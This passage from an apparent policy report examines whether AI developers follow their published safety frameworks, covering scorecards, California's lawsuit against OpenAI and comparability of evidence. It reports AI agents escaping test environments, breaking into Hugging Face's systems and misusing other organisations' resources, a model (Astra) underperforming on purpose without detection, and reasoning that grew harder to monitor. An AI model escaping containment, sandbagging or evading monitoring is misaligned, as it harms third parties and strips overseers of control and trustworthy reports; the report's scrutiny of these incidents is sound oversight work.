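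The companies' responses may also be growing more alike. In September, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before broader internal use, along with monitoring of everything the model did, including its reasoning. Anthropic had introduced a similar alignment review for Mythos Preview in February, also before wide internal use. The attack may have influenced OpenAI's decision to add this checkpoint more than any framework did, although the company could already have been planning it.

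### Missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy several laws, including SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by not following the framework. The framework sorts models into three risk tiers, but Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra in any of its four risk categories: cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

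OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation.

Forlini presents the tiers as a firm commitment for every new model, but the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, without specifying that the details will include a tier. The strength of the allegation therefore varies by category:

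| Category | What the framework contains | Strength of the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tier 3 uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold | Weak for Astra, since OpenAI published the Critical rating |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | For biology and chemistry, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical thresholds | Weak wherever OpenAI published a High or Critical rating |
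| Harmful manipulation | No defined tiers | Weak, because there was no tier to assign |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly described as exploratory | Stronger, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category |

Publishing Astra's loss-of-control tier would have given readers new information. A model reaches Tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI had reported that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to, so readers might have wanted to know whether that was enough for Tier 2.

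OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it should have an internal record of either a loss-of-control tier or a decision that assigning one was not practicable. An investigator could ask for that record.

Even if a case succeeded, the fine would be small for OpenAI. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, and Gallagher puts the company's valuation at $730 billion. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

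### The California lawsuit

The legal response to the Hugging Face attack mostly did not rely on SB 53, whose reporting threshold the attack had not met, according to Pho. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated other laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. Fifteen states joined the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

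OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description.

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large). The front page does not cite SB 53, but a violation of another law can support a claim under section 17200, so SB 53 could still play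 some part in the case.

Everything in the complaint is allegation until OpenAI admits it or the state proves it. The state's main claims about OpenAI's conduct are these:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
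- The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.
- OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.
- It "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The last claim is the closest to an alleged breach of a framework, but Bonta doesn't specify in the complaint's introduction which policies he means. They could include the Preparedness Framework, or they could be unpublished security procedures. The lawsuit is therefore not yet evidence that OpenAI broke its framework, even if every claim in the introduction is true.

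Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not directly comparable to the four break-ins Anthropic has publicly described, because a loss of control need not involve breaking into anyone's systems, and because OpenAI gave its figure to a prosecutor while Anthropic chose what to announce.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when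 agents depart from its instructions or goals.

Pusateri's defence relies on the similarity between companies, and the breakouts elsewhere give it some support, but it covers only part of the complaint. If OpenAI told the public that its test environments were secure when it had reason to know otherwise, that statement would still be false even if Google or Meta had the same weakness.

### Whether breaches can be counted

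The obvious way to use these cases is to count them for each company and treat the company with the most as the least reliable. The trouble is that outsiders can catch a company breaking a precise promise much more easily than a vague one. Let $v_k$ be the chance that a company departs from promise $k$, and $d_k$ the chance that an outsider can show it. The expected number of demonstrable breaches is:

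$$B = \sum_k v_k\, d_k$$

Suppose one company makes ten precise promises and has a 10% chance of breaking each, and outsiders can demonstrate 80% of the breaches. Another makes ten vague promises and has a 40% chance of breaking each, but outsiders can demonstrate only 10% of the breaches. On average, outsiders could demonstrate 0.8 breaches by the first company and 0.4 by the second. Judged by demonstrable breaches, the first company looks twice as bad, although it breaks its promises a quarter as often.

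Gallagher's article on broken commitments describes cases involving Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but none involving Meta. Meta may have kept all its promises. But it may also be benefiting from the "uniquely enable" condition, because of which an outsider could hardly ever show that Meta had broken its promise to stop development.

The bias is weaker than the formula suggests in one respect, because vague wording doesn't prevent accusations. Only xAI's limit and Anthropic's 30-day deadline contained numbers, but the Midas Project also made accusations over "material" improvements and tiers used "where appropriate and practicable". Vague wording does make an accusation very hard to settle, though even xAI's numerical limit left room to argue about which models the rule covered.

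A tally has other problems. The Midas Project brought most of the cases, so the record partly reflects where it chose to look. Nobody keeps a matching list of promises that companies kept, so the number of breaches can't be turned into a rate. The cases also range in seriousness from a late document to absent safeguards.

These objections invalidate a ranking of companies by number of breaches, but they are much weaker against the individual cases. Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit by 21.9 percentage points, regardless of how few promises other companies made. OpenAI explained its reading of a clause in the same document that announced the model, so nobody outside the company had a chance to object to that reading before the release.

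A company's response to a conflict between its framework and its conduct is also informative, since it can either change its conduct to comply or rewrite the framework to fit what it did.

| Case | What the dispute came down to | What followed the disputed conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy | OpenAI said it would make its own reading explicit in future versions |
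| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Which model it ran on, and what Google had tested | Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Whether the limit covered coding models | Grok 4.1 Thinking apparently scored just inside the limit |
| Mythos Preview | The meaning of "public" and "significant" | Anthropic reworded the rule on internal use on 2 April |

OpenAI's written framework is becoming closer to what the company does. xAI's later score of 49% is at least consistent with the limit having some influence, though a model could also get that score by chance. Anthropic's new wording, which compares a model's risks with those of models covered by an earlier risk report, may have been a routine correction. Four cases are too few to show a trend, but unlike counting breaches, comparing text with conduct doesn't automatically favour companies with vague frameworks.

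Gallagher predicts that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. Public counts of breaches could speed this up, and so may California's fines, because a company's safest response to either is to promise less. If the frameworks became vaguer and accusations stopped, a reader of the counts would think compliance had improved.

Investigators with legal powers can reduce the bias. A subpoena for test dates, internal messages or an unpublished risk tier raises $d_k$ most for vague promises, where outsiders have almost no information to begin with. The California lawsuit may also show that vague public assurances carry some legal risk. A court can find a claim of "robust monitoring" misleading if the company had evidence that its monitoring was failing, even though the phrase has no numerical definition. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with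 public information and redacted messages, so even a prosecutor may struggle to get the records.

Without those powers, outsiders could still make a fairer tally by checking every promise in each framework over the same period and recording whether the company kept it, broke it, or published too little to tell. In the invented example, about nine of the ten promises from the company with vague promises would fall in the last category, so it would no longer look more reliable than the other company.

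## Scorecards that grade companies on conduct

Checking every company against the same list of promises is fairer than counting accusations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments the companies had made to the Biden administration. Most made them in 2023, when hardly any had a safety framework, but the commitments cover some of the same topics as the frameworks, including tests for dangerous abilities and protection of model weights.

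### The promises to the White House

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI did not sign.

The commitments are vague, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. A "no" meant they had found too little public evidence of the practice, not that the company had broken its promise.

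The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
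|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking their own models to find dangers | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies whose models produced neither audio nor images got full marks by default. The eight companies whose models did produce them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

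The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 22.9% in their results and 17% in their abstract. The average is 22.9% if Palantir, which they did not consider a frontier developer, gets full marks by default, and 17% if it gets zero. Ten other companies scored zero, and only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

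The study is meant to measure conduct, but the researchers based some points on policy documents. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic got the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy referred to such a programme. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against it, so a high score is also weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks.

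The scores also don't show what the promises achieved, since a company may have done the same things before it signed. But they do give a baseline, and asking the same 30 questions about the same companies today would show whether Google and Meta had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in what they can document.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including news reports and test scores as well as the companies' own documents. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

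Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral, a French company, came last with 0.33. The evidence predates the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra, so the grades reflect neither.

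Two of the domains allow a rough comparison of text with practice. In the safety frameworks domain, reviewers graded the published policies using criteria from SaferAI, which also produced the 65-criterion grading of framework texts. In the risk assessment domain, they graded how companies had tested their current flagship models. The institute says this domain focuses on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". The numbers in the table are the values the index assigns to each letter grade.

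| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) |
| Meta | C- (1.7) | D+ (1.3) |
| xAI | D (1.0) | D- (0.7) |
| Z.ai | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | F (0) |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) |

The two rankings agree closely. The nine companies form 36 pairs, and in 27 of them the company with the better framework grade also has the better risk assessment grade. The other nine pairs are tied on at least one of the two grades.

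Some differences do not show in the letter grades, however. Every company's overall score is higher than the average of its six converted letters, which suggests that the institute rounds down. If so, an F can stand for anything from zero to just under 0.7. The institute says that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, although three companies share its C+. On the unrounded scores, Anthropic therefore ranks above OpenAI for its framework but below it for risk assessment, so at least one pair of companies changes order between the two categories.

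### Whether framework grades predict practice

The table would probably look much the same if the frameworks had no influence on testing. It is therefore weak evidence that companies with better frameworks test their models better, or that a reader can judge a company's practice from its framework.

Four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) had no public framework, and all got an F for risk assessment. They contribute a lot to the agreement between the columns, but they can't show whether a better framework goes with better testing. Z.ai and Alibaba still got a D- for frameworks, because reviewers gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. Of the other five companies, three have the same risk assessment grade. The main remaining pattern is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do better than Meta, and Meta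 does better than xAI. Differences in money, staff or attention to safety could explain that order in both columns.

The same panel also gave both sets of grades, so a reviewer who thinks well of Anthropic may be generous to it in both domains. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how many reviewers graded both domains or whether those who did were more consistent than the rest.

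The evidence for the two domains overlaps as well. The grading sheets set out the evidence that reviewers saw, and their risk assessment entries for the leading companies usually start with the verdict each company reached under its own framework. For example, the entry on biology for GPT-5.5 starts with OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High. A company without a framework has no such verdict to report, so the risk assessment grade depends partly on whether a company has a framework and publishes the verdicts it reaches under it.

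The grades for current harms, a third domain, offer a partial check because they depend less on what companies choose to disclose. The reviewers relied more on reported incidents and on benchmarks compiled by outsiders. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- without any framework, above Meta (D-) and xAI (F), which both have one. Of the 36 pairs of companies, 26 are in the same order as for frameworks, five are tied and five are reversed. Some of the weaker agreement is expected, because this domain covers matters such as privacy and children's safety that frameworks mostly don't address. But it also suggests that framework grades are a poorer guide to a company's record when the evidence comes from outside the company.

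The grading sheets are more useful than the grades for studying convergence. They list what each company decided about biology for its flagship model:

- Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, and kept its stronger protections.
- OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High.
- Meta rated its model Muse Spark as high risk without safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. It judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower once the safeguards were in place.
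- Google DeepMind put Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert level that comes before its threshold.
- xAI published test scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign it a level of risk.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both began adding protections without proof that their models were dangerous. Meta's decision means a third company has done the same, which is better evidence of convergence in practice than any two matching letter grades. Google DeepMind's verdict doesn't count against convergence, since its model may have been less capable in biology or its threshold may have been higher.

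The sheets also contain some facts about outside testing that can be compared across companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks. Outside testers finished testing Meta's model before Meta began using it widely in-house, but finished testing OpenAI's only after OpenAI had begun doing so, a difference the grades don't show.

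### Changes since the previous edition

Unlike most evidence on conduct, the index covers two dates with nearly the same criteria, since 35 of its 37 indicators come from the winter 2025 edition. The overall grades of the five leading developers ranged from C+ to D in winter 2025 and from C+ to F in summer 2026. Meta rose from D to D+, xAI fell from D to F, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the institute's table, but its grade is still C+ in the text. Its score of 2.28 is just below the boundary between the two grades.

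The grades suggest that the companies' conduct has diverged a little, but a change of one or two grades over half a year is too small to separate from the effects of a missing survey response, two new indicators and an added panel member. xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, so its grade may have fallen partly because the reviewers had less information. The new indicators cover safety incidents and military use, and reviewers heavily criticised xAI over reports that people had used its model Grok to make sexual images of minors. That is a serious failing, but it reveals little about whether xAI follows its framework on weapons or loss of control.

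The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. This finding is about the companies' written commitments rather than their conduct.

### Scoring silence as failure

Both scorecards tend to treat a lack of public evidence as a lack of the practice. Suppose a company follows a share $p$ of the practices on a list and publishes adequate evidence for a share $d$ of those it follows. Its expected score is:

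$$S = p \times d$$

Suppose Heron's developer follows 27 of 30 practices but publishes evidence for only 15, so it scores 50%. A rival follows 20 and publishes evidence for 18, so it scores 60%. The rival ranks higher because it is more open, even though it is less careful. The 53.3% average in the White House study could in principle mean that companies kept about half of their promises and documented everything, or kept them all and documented about half.

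This problem probably affects the scores for protecting weights most, because companies have good reason not to reveal how they guard their models. Anthropic and OpenAI each lost a point, though neither zero shows that the protection was missing. Anthropic's policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention weights, and the researchers found no evidence that OpenAI had a programme against insider threats.

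Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release. For Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the institute's staff found no public mention of such testing. Z.ai's answer is evidence that no such testing took place, while the other three companies might have done some without announcing it. All four got the same F for risk assessment in the index. Silence can also mislead when the evidence is in another document. The sheet on independent review of safety evaluations has "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, although METR had already reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Those reviews did not specifically assess the tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which may be why the institute left them out.

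Openness can also lower a grade. OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place, and reviewers criticised the testing as late. The institute also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. The sheets give no such timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and neither company received that recommendation.

Wang and colleagues conceded that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and that a company might keep its promises without showing it. They argued that it was still fair to judge companies on what they disclosed, because the companies had made high-profile public promises and had spoken in favour of transparency. The same rule applied to every company, and a company could raise its score by publishing more. They also thought most companies could disclose more without weakening their security, since at least one company had given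 evidence for each of the three practices on protecting model weights.

That is a good argument for holding companies responsible for their silence. A promise that nobody can check does little for public trust, which was one of the stated purposes of the commitments. But the argument doesn't make silence evidence of carelessness. A low score supports the claim that a company hasn't shown it keeps its promises, but people who quote the scores often need to show that the company has broken them.

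The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. To limit this problem, it chose indicators for which meaningful evidence exists. It left out investment in protecting model weights, for example, because companies rarely publish it. The survey let companies fill gaps, and the institute gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation because Chinese companies have less reason to publish voluntary policies. These measures are sensible, but leaving out weight security means that a company could neglect it without lowering its grade. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

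In one domain, information sharing, the institute means to measure openness, so it is fair to mark a company down for silence. Even there, two of the ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still manage its risks well.

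A company that discloses little does badly on a scorecard but looks good in a count of alleged breaches. A company that does badly on both measures deserves more suspicion than one that does badly on only one. Among the five leading developers, xAI is the clearest example of doing badly on both.

This bias could also make companies appear to converge. If the less open companies comply with California's disclosure rules, their $d$ will rise towards that of the leaders, and their scores will rise with it even if they test their models as before. A scorecard that marked undocumented practices as unknown would at least show how much of the change came from disclosure.

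## How much evidence each developer publishes and whether it can be compared

Marking a practice as unknown requires knowing which evidence is missing. The table shows this for eleven developers as of 5 December 2026. "Present" means a public example exists, "absent" means there is good reason to think none exists, and "not found" means no public example turned up, though one may exist. Dates are those of first publication for frameworks and of a recent example for everything else.

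| Developer | Framework | Threshold decision | Safeguard report | Outside review | Framework-attributed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Present, September 2023 | Present, November 2026 | Present, August 2026 | Present, November 2026 | Not found |
| OpenAI | Present, December 2023 | Present, September 2026 | Present, September 2026 | Present, October 2026 | Present, August–September 2026 |
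| Google DeepMind | Present, May 2024 | Present, October 2026 | Present, October 2026 | Present, early 2026 | Not found |
| Meta | Present, February 2025 | Present, by June 2026 | Present, by June 2026 | Present, early 2026 | Not found |
| xAI | Present, February 2025 | Not found | Present, April 2026 | Not found | Not found |
| Amazon | Present, February 2025 | Present, July 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
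| Microsoft | Present, February 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Mistral | Absent, June 2026 | Absent, June 2026 | Not found | Not found | Absent, June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Absent, June 2026 | Absent, June 2026 | Not found | Not found | Absent, June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Absent, June 2026 | Absent, June 2026 | Not found | Not found | Absent, June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Absent, June 2026 | Absent, June 2026 | Not found | Absent before release, June 2026 | Absent, June 2026 |

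Seven of the eleven developers have published a framework, five have published a threshold decision, four have had some kind of outside review, and one has attributed a delay to its framework. Evidence is scarcer the more directly it concerns what developers do. The four developers without a published framework have no published thresholds to decide on and no framework to attribute a delay to. Their "absent" entries for threshold decisions and delays therefore follow from the first column and show nothing more about what they do.

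Google has published much more evidence since February, when it answered questions about its Deep Think update with two short statements. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate assessments for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as well as jailbreak tests of the safeguards and sections on testing by outsiders. Google had withheld Argon from the general public on 30 September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That makes it the third leading developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to hold back a model over safety. There is no clear public sign that Google's framework required this, so the last cell in its row remains "not found".

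xAI's row has a gap in the middle. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains tests for help with weapons, hacking and manipulation, which the company ran under its own framework. But test scores are not a decision. The Future of Life Institute complained that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and no test results on automated AI research. A company without such a procedure may never need to announce a verdict.

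Amazon evaluated its model Nova Premier under its framework in July 2025 and concluded that the model was safe to release. Mistral has not published a framework, which breaks the promise it made by signing the Seoul commitments. But it also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers send their frameworks to the European Commission and may publish only a summary, so Mistral might have a framework that only the Commission has seen.

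The same word in a table cell can stand for very different amounts of evidence. The table marks outside review as "present" for both Anthropic and Meta, but Anthropic's reviews fill hundreds of pages, while Meta's consists mainly of its part in METR's four-company pilot.

### What is known about Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published no frameworks of their own. China's many texts about AI safety come instead from research institutes, the state and an industry association.

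The closest equivalent to a Western framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line. This shows that Chinese researchers think about dangerous capabilities in much the same way as their American colleagues, but not that any company does, since the framework isn't binding.

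Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. Under the accompanying technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. California's law sets no pass mark. However, the Chinese standard's 31 listed risks are mostly about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. A filing is therefore decent evidence that a company tested what its chatbot would say about politics, but almost no evidence that it tested whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. The test results are also not public, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

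China also has a national AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guidance on sorting risks and choosing countermeasures, and lists it among the voluntary initiatives.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments through a national industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more transparent. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, so Z.ai's framework is overdue, as is Mistral's.

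There is little evidence that the companies act on any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten published biology and chemistry tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. A year later, the institute still gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. It credited Alibaba with safety work by its Qwen and security teams, and Z.ai with some real preparation for incidents. But it attributed the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and described Z.ai's and Alibaba's deference to the government on extreme risks as "complete passivity".

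The evidence about the models is better than the evidence about the companies, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

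These tests show that DeepSeek's refusals were weak in 2025. They don't show whether anyone at DeepSeek ran the same tests before release and decided to go ahead, which is the kind of decision a framework is supposed to govern. For the closed American models, outsiders can read long accounts of how the company decided, but they have to take many of the results on trust.

### Why the evidence doesn't line up

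In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks because most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standardised external audits existed. They also found a lack of evidence on how far companies meet their voluntary commitments and what stops them. The frameworks' newness is becoming less of an obstacle, and California's law has added to what American developers publish, though more disclosure doesn't automatically make companies comparable.

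Developers' evidence is hard to compare partly because "threshold" has several meanings, sometimes within one company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm. Google also sets lower alert thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Whether Gemini crossed a threshold therefore depends on which threshold is meant.

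The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, separates thresholds for what a model can do from thresholds for whether it is acceptable to release with safeguards. Meta rated Muse Spark "high" on the first and "moderate" or lower on the second, so its place in a comparison depends on which rating the researcher uses. The forum adds that some companies measure risk against a fixed historical standard, and others against what is already on the market. It concedes that the second approach can lead to "risk creep", in which each release makes the next look harmless.

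Developers also differ in what they judge. In its October report on Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". A month later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Google was describing the present, while Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and on the pace of the whole company. Both statements could be true even if the two companies were in the same position, so they don't show that Anthropic is further ahead or more candid.

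Differences in timing also make the evidence harder to compare. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. A system card published on release day may therefore describe a model that staff have already relied on for months. A company that releases four models in seven weeks, as Google did this autumn, will nearly always have more recent evidence than one that releases two a year.

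Redactions and government disclosures are both uneven. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the institute presented aggregated results. The public therefore can't compare companies using what may be the world's best set of like-for-like tests.

The last obstacle is that some developers may never have reached the thresholds. Suppose three of eight developers have models that crossed a biology threshold, and all three added the safeguards they had promised. The compliance rate is 37.5% if every developer is counted, but 100% if only those whose promise applied are counted. Microsoft's nearly empty row might partly reflect this. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, so a company can stay out of the count by testing less thoroughly.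 Independent capability tests help check these decisions. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on hacking, so it is no longer safe to assume that DeepSeek and Z.ai are too far behind for cyber thresholds to matter.

### An example with missing evidence

Suppose seven of eight developers promise to have outsiders test each model before release. Public evidence shows that four of the eight did so and one did not. Nobody outside the other three knows whether they did.

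The text is at 87.5%. To find the limits for practice, assume first that none of the unknown developers tested, and then that all of them did. If $y$ developers are known to have tested, $u$ are unknown and $N$ is the total, the true share $P$ lies between:

$$\frac{y}{N} \le P \le \frac{y+u}{N}$$

Here the range is 4/8 to 7/8, or 50% to 87.5%, so the gap between text and practice is anywhere from 0 to 37.5 percentage points. Counting silence as failure gives 50%, while leaving out the three unknown cases gives four out of five, or 80%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but each relies on an unstated guess about those three companies.

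Even a gap of zero between the number of developers that promised to test and the number that did wouldn't prove that each one kept its promise. If seven promised and seven tested, the developer that made no promise may have tested anyway, while the one known not to have tested had promised to. The comparison has to match each company's promise with that company's conduct.

This comparison covers a single date, so it can't show whether the companies are converging. Suppose that a year earlier four of the eight had made the promise, two were known to have tested, two were known not to have, and it was unknown whether the other four had. The share that had tested would then have been between 25% and 75%. Over the year, the share making the promise would have risen by 37.5 points, while the share that tested could have changed by anything from a 25-point fall to a 62.5-point rise.

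Now suppose an investigator settles the four old cases and finds that one of those developers had tested and three had not. Three of eight tested in the first year, so practice has definitely risen, by at least 12.5 points. It still may not have converged, because eight companies are least alike when they split four against four. One way to measure this is to count the pairs of developers that differ, out of the 28 possible pairs. In the first year, 15 pairs differed. The second year depends on the three unknown developers:

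| Developers that tested in the second year | Share | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 16 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 15 |
| 6 | 75% | 12 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 7 |

The developers' promises converged, as the number of pairs whose promises differed fell from 16 to 7. Their practice converged only if at least two of the three developers whose testing is unknown did test. If none did, practice became slightly less alike, even though more developers were testing than before.

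### Common forms and a public taxonomy

The simplest proposal is to have every company answer the same questions. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models already does this for transparency in general. Its *Google Transparency Report* lists each question with the company's answer, a score and the rule for awarding the point. Under one rule, a company gets the point for disclosing how it pays for licensed data if it describes the terms or indicates that its contracts forbid it to. This distinguishes a company that gives a reason for not disclosing from one that says nothing, which the safety scorecards mostly fail to do.

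A shared reporting form makes developers' reports comparable only if its questions are narrow. The G7 countries have a common reporting framework for AI developers, but Bengio and colleagues still found substantial variation among the reports. Examples of narrow questions are which model the company tested, when staff first used it, when each test ended, which version of the framework applied, what the verdict was, and what the company left out. Answers to two such questions would have largely settled the dispute over Deep Think.

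OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Unlike release-day documents, the documentation would cover the period when the Hugging Face hack happened. But a safety case is a long argument that each company builds in its own way, so safety cases may be rather poor for comparing five companies, even though they may be excellent for judging one.

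Martino Lena wants to make companies' judgement calls comparable. She proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain a public list of the steps in a model's life where a developer has to make a choice that can't be settled by science. Each company would record its decision at each step and the principle behind it. The office wouldn't dictate the choices, but it could see which companies make similar ones and ask the outliers to explain theirs.

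One of her examples shows how this might work. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. That decision is currently documented in one section of one system card. Under her scheme, every developer would have to record how much loss of monitoring it had accepted and why, and readers could compare the answers.

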